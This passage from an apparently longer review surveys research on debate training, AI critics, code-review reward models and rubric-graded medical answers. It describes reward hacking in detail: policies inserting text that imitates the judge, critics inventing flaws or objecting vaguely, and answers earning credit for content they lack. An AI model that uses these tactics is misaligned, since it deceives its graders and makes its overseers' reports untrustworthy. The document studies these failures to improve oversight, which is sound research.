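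The theorem has other limits. The published bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10, so the prover can introduce only a few subclaims at a time. The result also describes players who have found nearly optimal strategies, and training may not produce such strategies. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition.

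### A stronger policy and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that trained a large model through debate. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers. The judge could solve about 67% of them itself, and the policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

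The policy played both proposer and critic, under different instructions. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic wrote a critique of it. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled eight verdicts for each debate, and if six favored the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, they also trained the policy on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and on the true answers. The table shows accuracy on problems outside the training set.

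| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Leveled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Without an answer key, a developer training on the judge alone would see the reward keep rising and would not know when to stop. The two-point difference is also less certain than the reported 99.9% probability suggests, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes it overconfident. They trained three models on the judge alone, four with debate and one on the true answers.

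Without a critic, the policy learned to write text that imitated the judge or an approving critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included such text. Meanwhile, the policy's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy answered 128, on the assumption that the last letter would always be typed next, but the correct answer is 704. It then added that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would easily follow the logic, and the judge accepted the answer.

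As in Zhou's experiment with grade-school problems, these errors were convincing, but a more careful judge could have caught them. The policy also learned to declare some problems flawed, a claim that may be harder to refute than a numerical answer, but Kenton and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

Tricks of this kind seem to transfer easily from one problem to another. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, rewards from true answers carried over much less well to new problems, while rewards from the judge were less affected. Their explanation is that a weakness of the judge may be the same for every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

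### What the critic learned

Some critiques worked as the theory of debate intends. In one problem, the proposer had to minimize an expression with three positive unknowns and assumed a certain quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic replied that at this bound the corresponding cubic equation has only one real root, although the problem requires three. The judge could check this without solving the whole problem, and rejected the solution after working through the critic's claim.

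The critic also learned to object to correct solutions. It was instructed to confirm them, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. For example, it objected that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex. When the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, the critic claimed there was a contradiction in the treatment of a special case. The judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

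The results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favor longer texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a companion post with the same title as the paper, that the policy's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Even with the limit, critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic" error.

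Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because a developer would discard it after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. On this view, a dishonest critique does harm only if it teaches the proposer the wrong lesson.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to explain it in fewer than 50 words. Critics facing this judge invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Their valid objections were mostly about copying errors. Letting the proposer reply to the critique improved the judge's verdicts and raised the policy's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge, even though the replies also used capital letters and accused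 the critic. Replies did not help with the normal judge.

### Better answers from a worse judge

A second team ran a similar experiment in 2026 with smaller, openly available models. Qwen3-30B played both the proposer and the critic, Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, and the tasks were the harder problems from a collection of competition mathematics. In one version the critic spoke once, and in another the proposer replied and the critic then spoke a final time.

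Here the critic's language became harsher and less specific. It called solutions incomplete or said they fell short of a proper proof, without naming a step that failed. When it had two turns, it learned to approve the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, and in the two-turn version its verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. Yet the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training, ending higher than when it trained with the judge alone but lower than when it trained with true answers.

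Both results are possible because training compares solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts a correct solution with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and a share p of the solutions is correct, the average reward is p × a + (1 − p) × b. A correct solution then scores (1 − p) × (a − b) above the average. The proposer's incentive depends on the difference between a and b, and harsh critiques can lower both equally without changing that difference. The following invented figures illustrate this with 70% of the solutions correct.

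| | Mild critic | Harsh critic | Critic who always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Difference | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |
| Judge's verdicts that are right | 75% | 51% | 30% |

With the harsh critic, the judge is barely more accurate than chance, but a correct solution keeps the same advantage over a wrong one. That advantage disappears if the critic always wins, so the proposer stops learning to be correct. This would explain why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

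The harsh critiques are the closest example so far of training that moves a model toward claims its grader cannot check. A judge can test the claim that an equation has one real root, but not the claim that a solution falls short of some unstated standard. The evidence is still thin, because the team read transcripts without counting types of claims and the published curves come from a single random seed. The researchers also put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and that the team had restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning to work within this limit.

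### Judges who stop checking

A vague critique can succeed only if the judge accepts it without checking. Elasky and colleagues tested whether judges do this, using existing models with no further training. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model from the same family judged it. In some runs the stronger model also acted as a critic, which could agree with the solution. They then had the judges' responses reviewed for signs that the judge had worked through the problem on its own.

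The table gives the share of correct verdicts that relied on such checking. The ranges cover versions with and without further rounds of argument. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is an average of how well the judge identified right and wrong solutions.

| Judge | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% | +7 to +14 points |
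| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% | +16 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% | None |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% | None |

The first three judges treated the critique as a claim to check, and they accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when the proposer argued alone. The last two summarized what the critic had said, often without trying to confirm it.

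These two judges also had the least to gain, because their critics were no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's failure to check from that of a critic's lack of useful information. The programming figures also come from only about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict. The difference still matters for training, because if a judge repeats critiques without checking them, a critic gains nothing from being specific and can concentrate on sounding certain.

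Whether the critic needs training is less clear. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training with best-of-n, which samples many solutions and selects those the judge scores highest. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and weaker open models for the judges, and its main analysis covered 28 questions. On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection by the judge raised the judge's approval while accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy.

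Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where fixed critics did no better than the judge alone. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Best-of-n can only choose among solutions the model already writes, so the proposer cannot learn a new trick, such as imitating the judge, and reuse it across questions. A fixed critic may be enough against familiar errors but fail against ones that emerge during training. The Arcadia critics also had no hidden reasoning. They often raised several false objections before finding a valid one, which made the judge less likely to believe it.

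Letting the proposer reply helped on programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. On those proofs, giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

### Restricting what the critic may claim

Word limits have the best experimental support, because they kept the DeepMind runs stable at all three settings. But they don't make claims more specific, since a critic can fit either a counterexample or a vague accusation into 50 words. Kenton and colleagues also worry that the limit prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors. To test whether a critic could learn to explain better, they rewarded it for leading the judge to the true verdict. It improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones in a separate run, so knowing where an error lies was evidently easier than convincing this judge of it.

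The researchers who ran the Qwen experiment suggested two changes they had not tested. One was to penalize the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and the other was to have both sides make their final statements at the same time. The penalty would have to be large if the judge seldom recognizes spurious critiques. Suppose a false attack on a correct solution persuades the judge 30% of the time, earning a reward of 1, and the judge recognizes it as spurious 10% of the time. The attack's expected reward is positive unless the penalty is at least 3. A penalty of 3 would also deter some honest critiques. If a critique of a subtle error persuades the judge only 20% of the time and the judge mistakes it for spurious 10% of the time, its expected reward is 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.1, so the critic does better by saying nothing.

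A stricter rule is to ignore every critique that does not identify a particular error. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* to compare models on mathematics problems that are too hard for people to grade. A critic must supply a witness, meaning evidence that someone can verify from a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample, a failed test or two contradictory lines. A panel of models decides whether the witness is valid, and people decide when the models disagree. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a valid witness against it.

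This rule alone would favor answers too vague to contain a definite error. Marro and colleagues therefore also let the critic object that an answer cannot be checked with reasonable effort, an objection they call obscurity. The critic must point to the gap, such as an undefined symbol or an important claim without justification, and the answer loses if the objection holds. The factoring argument about RSA-2048 would lose this way because nobody could check all its ranges in time. A correct argument that is too long to check would also lose, as in prover-estimator debate.

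The researchers tested the method with eight models, which wrote 352 questions and 2,464 answers to each other's questions. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest, ruled on disputes much as people did, and replacing the human rulings with its own left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. But in 4.2% of the pairs of surviving answers to the same question, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong.

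None of these critics had trained against the judges, so the study does not show how well the rule would work under the training pressure that produced the harsh critiques in the Qwen experiment. Obscurity would be an obvious target for a trained critic, because almost every proof leaves something out and the critic could learn to present each omission as a serious gap. The judge would then have to decide which omissions matter, and that is harder than checking a counterexample.

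The rule also works only when a critic can demonstrate the error, such as by giving a counterexample. Marro and colleagues tested it only in mathematics and caution against using it where correctness is contested, such as in policy analysis or creative writing. A critic who finds a story's ending weak has no counterexample to offer, so a judge following the rule would have to dismiss the objection even if most readers shared it.

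## Code review: real bugs, invented bugs and matters of taste

Code review mixes errors that a critic can demonstrate with objections that come down to taste, often in the same critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out errors in code, reviewed a Python function that was supposed to refuse any file outside the directory "/safedir". The function only checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and CriticGPT objected that a directory with a similar name would pass. A grader can confirm this by asking for a file in "/safedir-old", which the function will open.

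The same critique included a complaint that the function opens files only for reading, which "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". No test could refute this claim, because it names no particular vulnerability and the user may have wanted a read-only function.

Other comments are definite but take a lot of work to check. For a short encryption program, CriticGPT generated warnings that importing a library under the name "Crypto" risks a collision with an older, insecure library, and that the program discards a tag needed to detect altered messages. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in this critique describes a bug that doesn't exist. A grader who doesn't know the library would have to read its documentation to find out which comments are wrong.

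### Training a critic on contractors' ratings

CriticGPT, a code reviewer from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, is now mainly of historical interest, but few later studies describe the training of such a model in as much detail. Contractors compared several critiques of the same program, recording whether each one caught a particular bug, missed a severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a fake problem. They also rated each critique's overall quality, and OpenAI used those overall ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

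Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the programs contained errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human critics came from the same pool of contractors, had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about fifty minutes on a program. CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs that contractors had planted. But the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, so the preference for CriticGPT does not mean that its individual comments were more reliable.

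Length accounts for part of this. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to catch a given bug, but also to include a trivial or invented one. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

CriticGPT's critiques contained nitpicks and invented bugs less often than ChatGPT's did. This is evidence against a drift toward trivial remarks, at least with these graders, who were instructed to prefer critiques without nitpicks. But the graders recorded only whether a critique contained at least one nitpick, and CriticGPT wrote fewer comments (about four per program at one typical setting, compared with about six for ChatGPT). Writing fewer comments can lower the rate per critique even if the share of comments that are nitpicks stays the same. If every comment had a 20% chance of being a nitpick, 59% of critiques with four comments would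 contain at least one, compared with 74% of those with six.

### Why contractors planted bugs first

Most of the programs in the training data contained a planted bug. A contractor inserted a subtle error into a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the error as if they had found it in a review. The contractor also checked that an existing critic model missed the error in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. The same contractor then rated critiques of the altered program.

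McAleese and colleagues chose this procedure partly because raters struggle to tell whether an obscure claim about a program is correct. Raters may also miss the same errors that the critique misses, and many unaltered programs have no severe errors to find. A planted bug gives raters one known error to check the critique against.

Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary poor answers was better overall, but agreed considerably more when the program had a planted bug.

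Critics trained without the altered programs performed far worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to GPT-4, which assessed them in place of human raters. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model. That is plausible, but leaving out the altered programs also removed many of the severe bugs from the training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disagreement.

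The answer key covers only the planted bug. If a critique names it and adds three dubious remarks, the remarks count against the critic only if the contractor recognizes them as dubious. The critic also learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which McAleese and colleagues mention without giving a count. In this respect, training moved the critic toward claims its graders could confirm, at the expense of other real errors.

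Critiques also failed to help with some questions that had a definite answer. In another experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. An early version of the critic did not significantly help them, because it usually could not find the bugs.

### Trading coverage against spurious comments

After training, McAleese and colleagues used a search method to control how many comments a critique contained. Each of CriticGPT's comments begins by quoting a passage of the program. The method forces the critic to start a new quotation, samples four ways of continuing, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It repeats this for four rounds, which yields 28 critiques, and selects the one with the highest value of

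reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

The number λ is the bonus for each additional comment. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The choice switches at λ = 0.2, where the bonus for three extra comments equals the 0.6 gap in score.

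Raising λ makes CriticGPT report more real problems and more spurious ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a model to write code, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts achieved a better balance than the model could alone at any setting. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

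### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

A contractor who rates critiques for pay has to read them, but an engineer can switch a noisy reviewer off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer with this in mind. It is part of the coding model GPT-5-Codex and its successor, and can search a whole code repository and run programs. They accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, and wanted its findings to maximize

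P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and C(saved) is the loss avoided if it is. The other terms are the effort of checking the finding and the additional damage if it is wrong. The invented figures below measure everything except the probability in minutes of an engineer's time, and count a false alarm as 15 minutes.

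| Comment | P(correct) | Saved if correct | Time to check | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bug | 0.90 | 60 | 10 | 54 − 10 − 1.5 = 42.5 |
| Doubtful bug | 0.20 | 60 | 10 | 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 |
| Style remark | 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 − 2 − 0.75 = −1.8 |
| Likely bug that is hard to check | 0.90 | 60 | 60 | 54 − 60 − 1.5 = −7.5 |

With the values for the two ordinary bugs, a finding is worth reporting when its probability of being correct is above one third, since (10 + 15) / (60 + 15) = 1/3. The style remark has negative utility although it is almost certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. The finding in the last row is probably correct but also has negative utility, because it takes an hour to check. The reviewer could make it worth reporting by supplying a failing test that cuts the checking time to five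 minutes, which would raise its utility to 47.5.

The formula discourages uncheckable claims only if the estimate of P(correct) is sound. A developer can check past estimates for bugs against what engineers later found. But it is unclear what would make a remark such as "this design is hard to maintain" correct, so a reviewer that overestimates its own judgment could assign the remark a high value.

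In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, the trained reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than GPT-5 shown only the changed lines. Trębacz and colleagues report that access to the repository and the ability to run code already improved GPT-5, and that dedicated training brought a further gain. An unimportant comment is not necessarily a subjective one, but the result suggests that training a reviewer that has these tools need not lead to more trivial comments.

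### Why an accepted comment may be wrong

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that people wrote and 46% for those that Codex wrote entirely. More than 80% of the reactions users left on comments were positive.

These rates measure whether authors found a comment worth acting on, which is related to whether it was right. But an author may add an unnecessary check because that takes less time than working out whether the reported bug exists, especially when Codex makes the change. Another author may ignore a real bug in code they plan to delete. Renaming a variable also counts as a code change, although the old name may have been just as good.

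*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 500,000 pull requests from GitHub's public activity record and used an LLM judge to match suggestions from many other tools to what the people who opened them did next. They acted on about 60–63% of suggestions at every level of severity, from naming and style to critical bugs. If a developer used acceptance as the reward, a remark about a name would therefore receive about the same reward as a report of a critical bug, and would probably be easier for the policy to produce.

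In a separate check, experts assessed 150 of the tools' comments without seeing how developers had responded. They judged 98.7% of the comments actionable, but only 60.7% identified a real issue. In this sample, specific comments that were wrong or only partly right were much more common than vague ones. Tools with more accurate comments, as judged by the experts, also tended to have higher acceptance rates (rank correlation 0.69 across 11 tools). A tool's acceptance rate is therefore informative about its overall accuracy, even though acceptance is a poor test of any one comment. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

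Tests on known bugs avoid the problem of acceptance, but they cannot score new findings. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, in which they gave their reviewer different amounts of computation and measured how many previously confirmed issues it found. If the reviewer reports an issue nobody has noticed before, it may be a valuable discovery or an invention, and people have to do further work to find out which. With training on known bugs alone, either some other grader would have to decide the reward for new findings, or they would all be treated as errors.

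### How much of a review is noise

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tried to score the remaining comments as well. It used 174 pull requests that had introduced a bug later found and fixed. An LLM judge classified each comment as a report of the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, first with a single pass over the code and then with repeated instructions to look for bugs it had missed.

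| Method | Known bugs found | Comments on the known bug | Other valid suggestions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 27.0% | 3.6% | 80.1% | 16.4% |
| Repeated search | 32.8% | 5.1% | 61.0% | 33.9% |

Pressure to find more bugs uncovered more of them, but it also doubled the share of comments that were noise. Most comments fell into the middle category, which includes both other real bugs and style improvements. A count of "useful" comments therefore does not show how many a grader could have tested.

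Later in the year, the same team got a different result in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026). In tests with four models and three LLM judges, repeated search increased both the share of known bugs found and the share of useful comments for every model. The trade-off in the first version may therefore reflect its set-up more than a general rule. The best systems again found only about a third of the known bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of them, although the judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful.

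People also find it hard to judge which review comments are useful. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, three experienced developers classified 60 comments, and pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. A reward model trained on such labels would partly learn individual developers' tastes.

In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn human review comments into automatic tests. Each test had to fail on the original code and pass once the code's author had addressed the comment. Of 1,313 comments, a filter kept 595 as specific, actionable and objectively verifiable, and 234 remained after further checks. Only 42 of the resulting tests run the code and examine its behavior, while the other 192 inspect its text or structure.

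A test that checks for specific text can turn a reviewer's preference into a requirement. In one pull request, a human reviewer wanted to replace a length-limited text field with an unlimited one. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it. Its comment failed because the test checked for the unlimited field by name. Four review tools passed between 20% and 32% of the tests, but when two researchers read 92 of the tools' comments, they judged 84% useful. The tools mostly raised different issues from the human reviewers, and a reward based on these tests would give them no credit for those issues.

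### Rewards that mix linter facts with a model's opinion

Some developers have tried to combine a checker's reliability with an LLM judge's wider coverage. Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé (2025), in *CRScore++*, used linters, which are programs that detect suspicious or untidy code by fixed rules, and tools that detect "code smells" such as overlong functions. They trained two small Qwen models in two stages:

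1. GPT-4o mini wrote example reviews that took the tools' findings into account, and the small models learned to imitate them.
2. The small models wrote 20 reviews for each of 5,000 code changes. An LLM judge scored these reviews for comprehensiveness, conciseness and relevance, and the models trained on pairs with clearly different scores.

The table shows the larger model's results on Python. The last column is GPT-4o mini's rating of how accurately the reviews used the tools' findings.

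| Stage | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness | Relevance | Accuracy in using tool findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 2.61 |
| After imitation | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 3.59 |
| After preference training | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 3.29 |

The accuracy fell during preference training for both model sizes in all three programming languages tested, although it stayed above its starting level. Kapadnis and colleagues nevertheless describe it as stable and conclude that the tools prevent factual errors. Over the same stage, the reviews became wordier and the judge rated them as more complete. This is the pattern to expect if a judge rewards the appearance of thoroughness more reliably than it checks each claim. Accuracy could also have fallen because longer reviews discuss the tools' findings in more detail, which creates more chances for error.

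GPT-4o mini also wrote the example reviews and did the final evaluation, so the improvement may come partly from learning GPT-4o mini's preferences. Human raters, who assessed reviews of about 33 code changes per language, likewise found the reviews more comprehensive and less concise after preference training.

Using linter findings in the reward does not remove matters of taste from it. A linter can establish that a function has 80 lines, but whether it should be shorter depends on the function and the team. A policy rewarded for repeating linter findings would make more checkable claims but would not necessarily find more bugs.

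Other reward designs have similar difficulties. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) tested rewards for resembling a human comment and for helping a second model repair the code. Resemblance is a weak standard if the human comments are unclear. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) found that 184 of 383 sampled pairs of code changes and human comments were unsuitable for training. Many of these comments asked for nothing definite or depended on information outside the visible code. A model trained on them would learn to guess what a reviewer might say. A reward for helping with repairs is closer to what a developer wants, though the second model may fix a bug that the comment only hints at.

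*Sphinx* (2026) describes code review as especially prone to reward hacking when an LLM judge supplies the reward. It instead derives a checklist of concrete, verifiable points from a reference review, rewards the policy for covering them and reduces the reward for excessive length. A vague remark then adds no reward and can lower it by making the review longer. A correct finding that is missing from the checklist also adds no reward, and tests on known bugs have the same gap.

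*CIVER* (2026) offers a way to check claims that are not on any list, using a separate model, the verifier, to score a critique before and after a change to the code. If the critique is that a loop skips the last item, repairing the loop should change the score considerably, but renaming an unrelated variable should barely change it. The remark that a design "feels fragile" would probably sound just as plausible after almost any repair, so this method should give it little support. In matched pairs of defective and repaired code, the trained system identified the defective version 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A critic trained against a verifier with that error rate would still have many mistakes to exploit.

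### Whether training changes the mix of comments

These studies show that reviews contain nitpicks, invented bugs and style remarks, but none compares the shares of checkable and subjective comments before and after training, so they don't show that training makes subjective comments more common. The closest evidence is the comparison of CriticGPT with ChatGPT, in which CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks per critique. The harsh, unspecific critiques in the Qwen debate experiment suggest the opposite effect, but that critic was rewarded for persuading a judge to reject solutions, and a code reviewer need not be.

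A comparison of comment counts before and after training would have to use the same code changes, because the mix of comments depends heavily on the code under review. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit labeled 35.0% of its comments as suggestions for restructuring on pull requests written by Claude Code, but 10.5% on those written by GitHub Copilot. A developer who compared reviews of different code from two different months could mistake such a difference for an effect of training.

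The count would also need a better definition than "nitpick", on which CriticGPT's raters often disagreed. A developer could adapt the method of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues and try to write a behavioral test for every comment from both versions of the reviewer. The share of comments that can be tested this way would measure checkability, and the share of those tests that confirm the reported bug would measure correctness. The correctness measure would not cover comments about readability, so people would still need to decide which of those were worth making.

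## Medical and science answers graded against rubrics

Checklists like the one in *Sphinx* can also replace an answer key for open-ended questions. When a patient asks about a low blood count, many different answers can be good, and no program can compare them all with a reference. Developers therefore write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for that question. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

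reward = Σ (w × g) / Σ w

Suppose a pregnant patient asks why her hemoglobin is low. The policy replies that pregnancy changes the volume and makeup of the blood, which can lower hemoglobin, and that she should talk to her doctor. The criteria below resemble ones in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), but the weights are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
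|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that plasma, the liquid part of blood, expands more than the red cells do, which dilutes the blood | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Advises the patient to see a healthcare provider | 3 | Met | Met |
| Contains no medically incorrect statements | 2 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The first criterion requires both a comparison and its consequence. The reply gives neither, but a judge who fills in both from context awards all five points. If the policy had written that red cells expand more than plasma, the same judge could have seen from the criterion that this was wrong. The general sentence is therefore safer when the policy might get the mechanism wrong.

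### General statements that earn specific credit

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. A patient asked how often to attend checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

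To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, compared with 93.1% when only general statements had been deleted. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 69.8% and 95.0%.

These rates allow a rough estimate of when a specific statement earns more credit than a general one. Suppose GPT-4o-mini credits a correct specific statement 93.1% of the time, a wrong one never, and a general one 82% of the time. Being specific then earns more only if the policy is right more than about 88% of the time, since 0.82 / 0.931 = 0.88. With GPT-5.4-mini the threshold is 73%. Both thresholds would be lower if the judges credited some wrong statements. The test used only answers that had already earned credit, so the rates may not hold for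 general statements overall.

When Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rewards from these two judges, the rewards rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The two training judges gave credit for missing content throughout training, but Fan and Yoon do not report a steady increase. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the incentive exists than that the model actually shifted toward general statements.

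As a remedy, they had the judge give three scores for each criterion and counted only the lowest. The scores measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. If the hemoglobin reply scored 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0, it would receive 0.1. They also reworded loose criteria during training, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Removing the evidence checks lowered the final results by 1.22 points on a set of difficult medical conversations and 2.59 points on questions about dental X-rays. Each result comes from a single training run. A judge that credits an answer with content it lacks may also score the presence of that content too high.

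### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, compared judges more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades did not influence the training.

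Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit. They calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Questions | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
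| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last column covers only new credit, so 65% is not the error rate for all credited criteria. The share may have risen partly because genuine improvements became rarer.

The policy did improve under the weak judge. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase in false credit under the weak judge, so a small policy's limitations do not explain the increase.

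Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by what had gone wrong.

| Failure | Share | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Gave full credit when the answer met only some of the requirements |
| Implicit content counted as explicit | 34.6% | Filled in a claim or reason that the answer did not state |
| Loose match | 29.4% | Accepted a related concept, or the right topic without the required claim |

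The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A careful reader could catch all three failures by comparing the answer with the criterion. The errors come from careless checking rather than from claims the judge cannot check, which is why a stronger judge helps so much.

A developer without a panel can still estimate when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

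### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria in the rubric. If the hemoglobin reply included a false claim about iron tablets, it would lose at most 2 of its 10 points, fewer than it gains by mentioning a doctor. If the rubric had no criterion about incorrect statements, the false claim would not lower the score.

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The preference for the untrained policy may come partly from the instructions for judging without the rubric, which were to rank a long answer with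 several errors below a short, accurate one.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The table shows how often the answers met each kind of criterion before and after training.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
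| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
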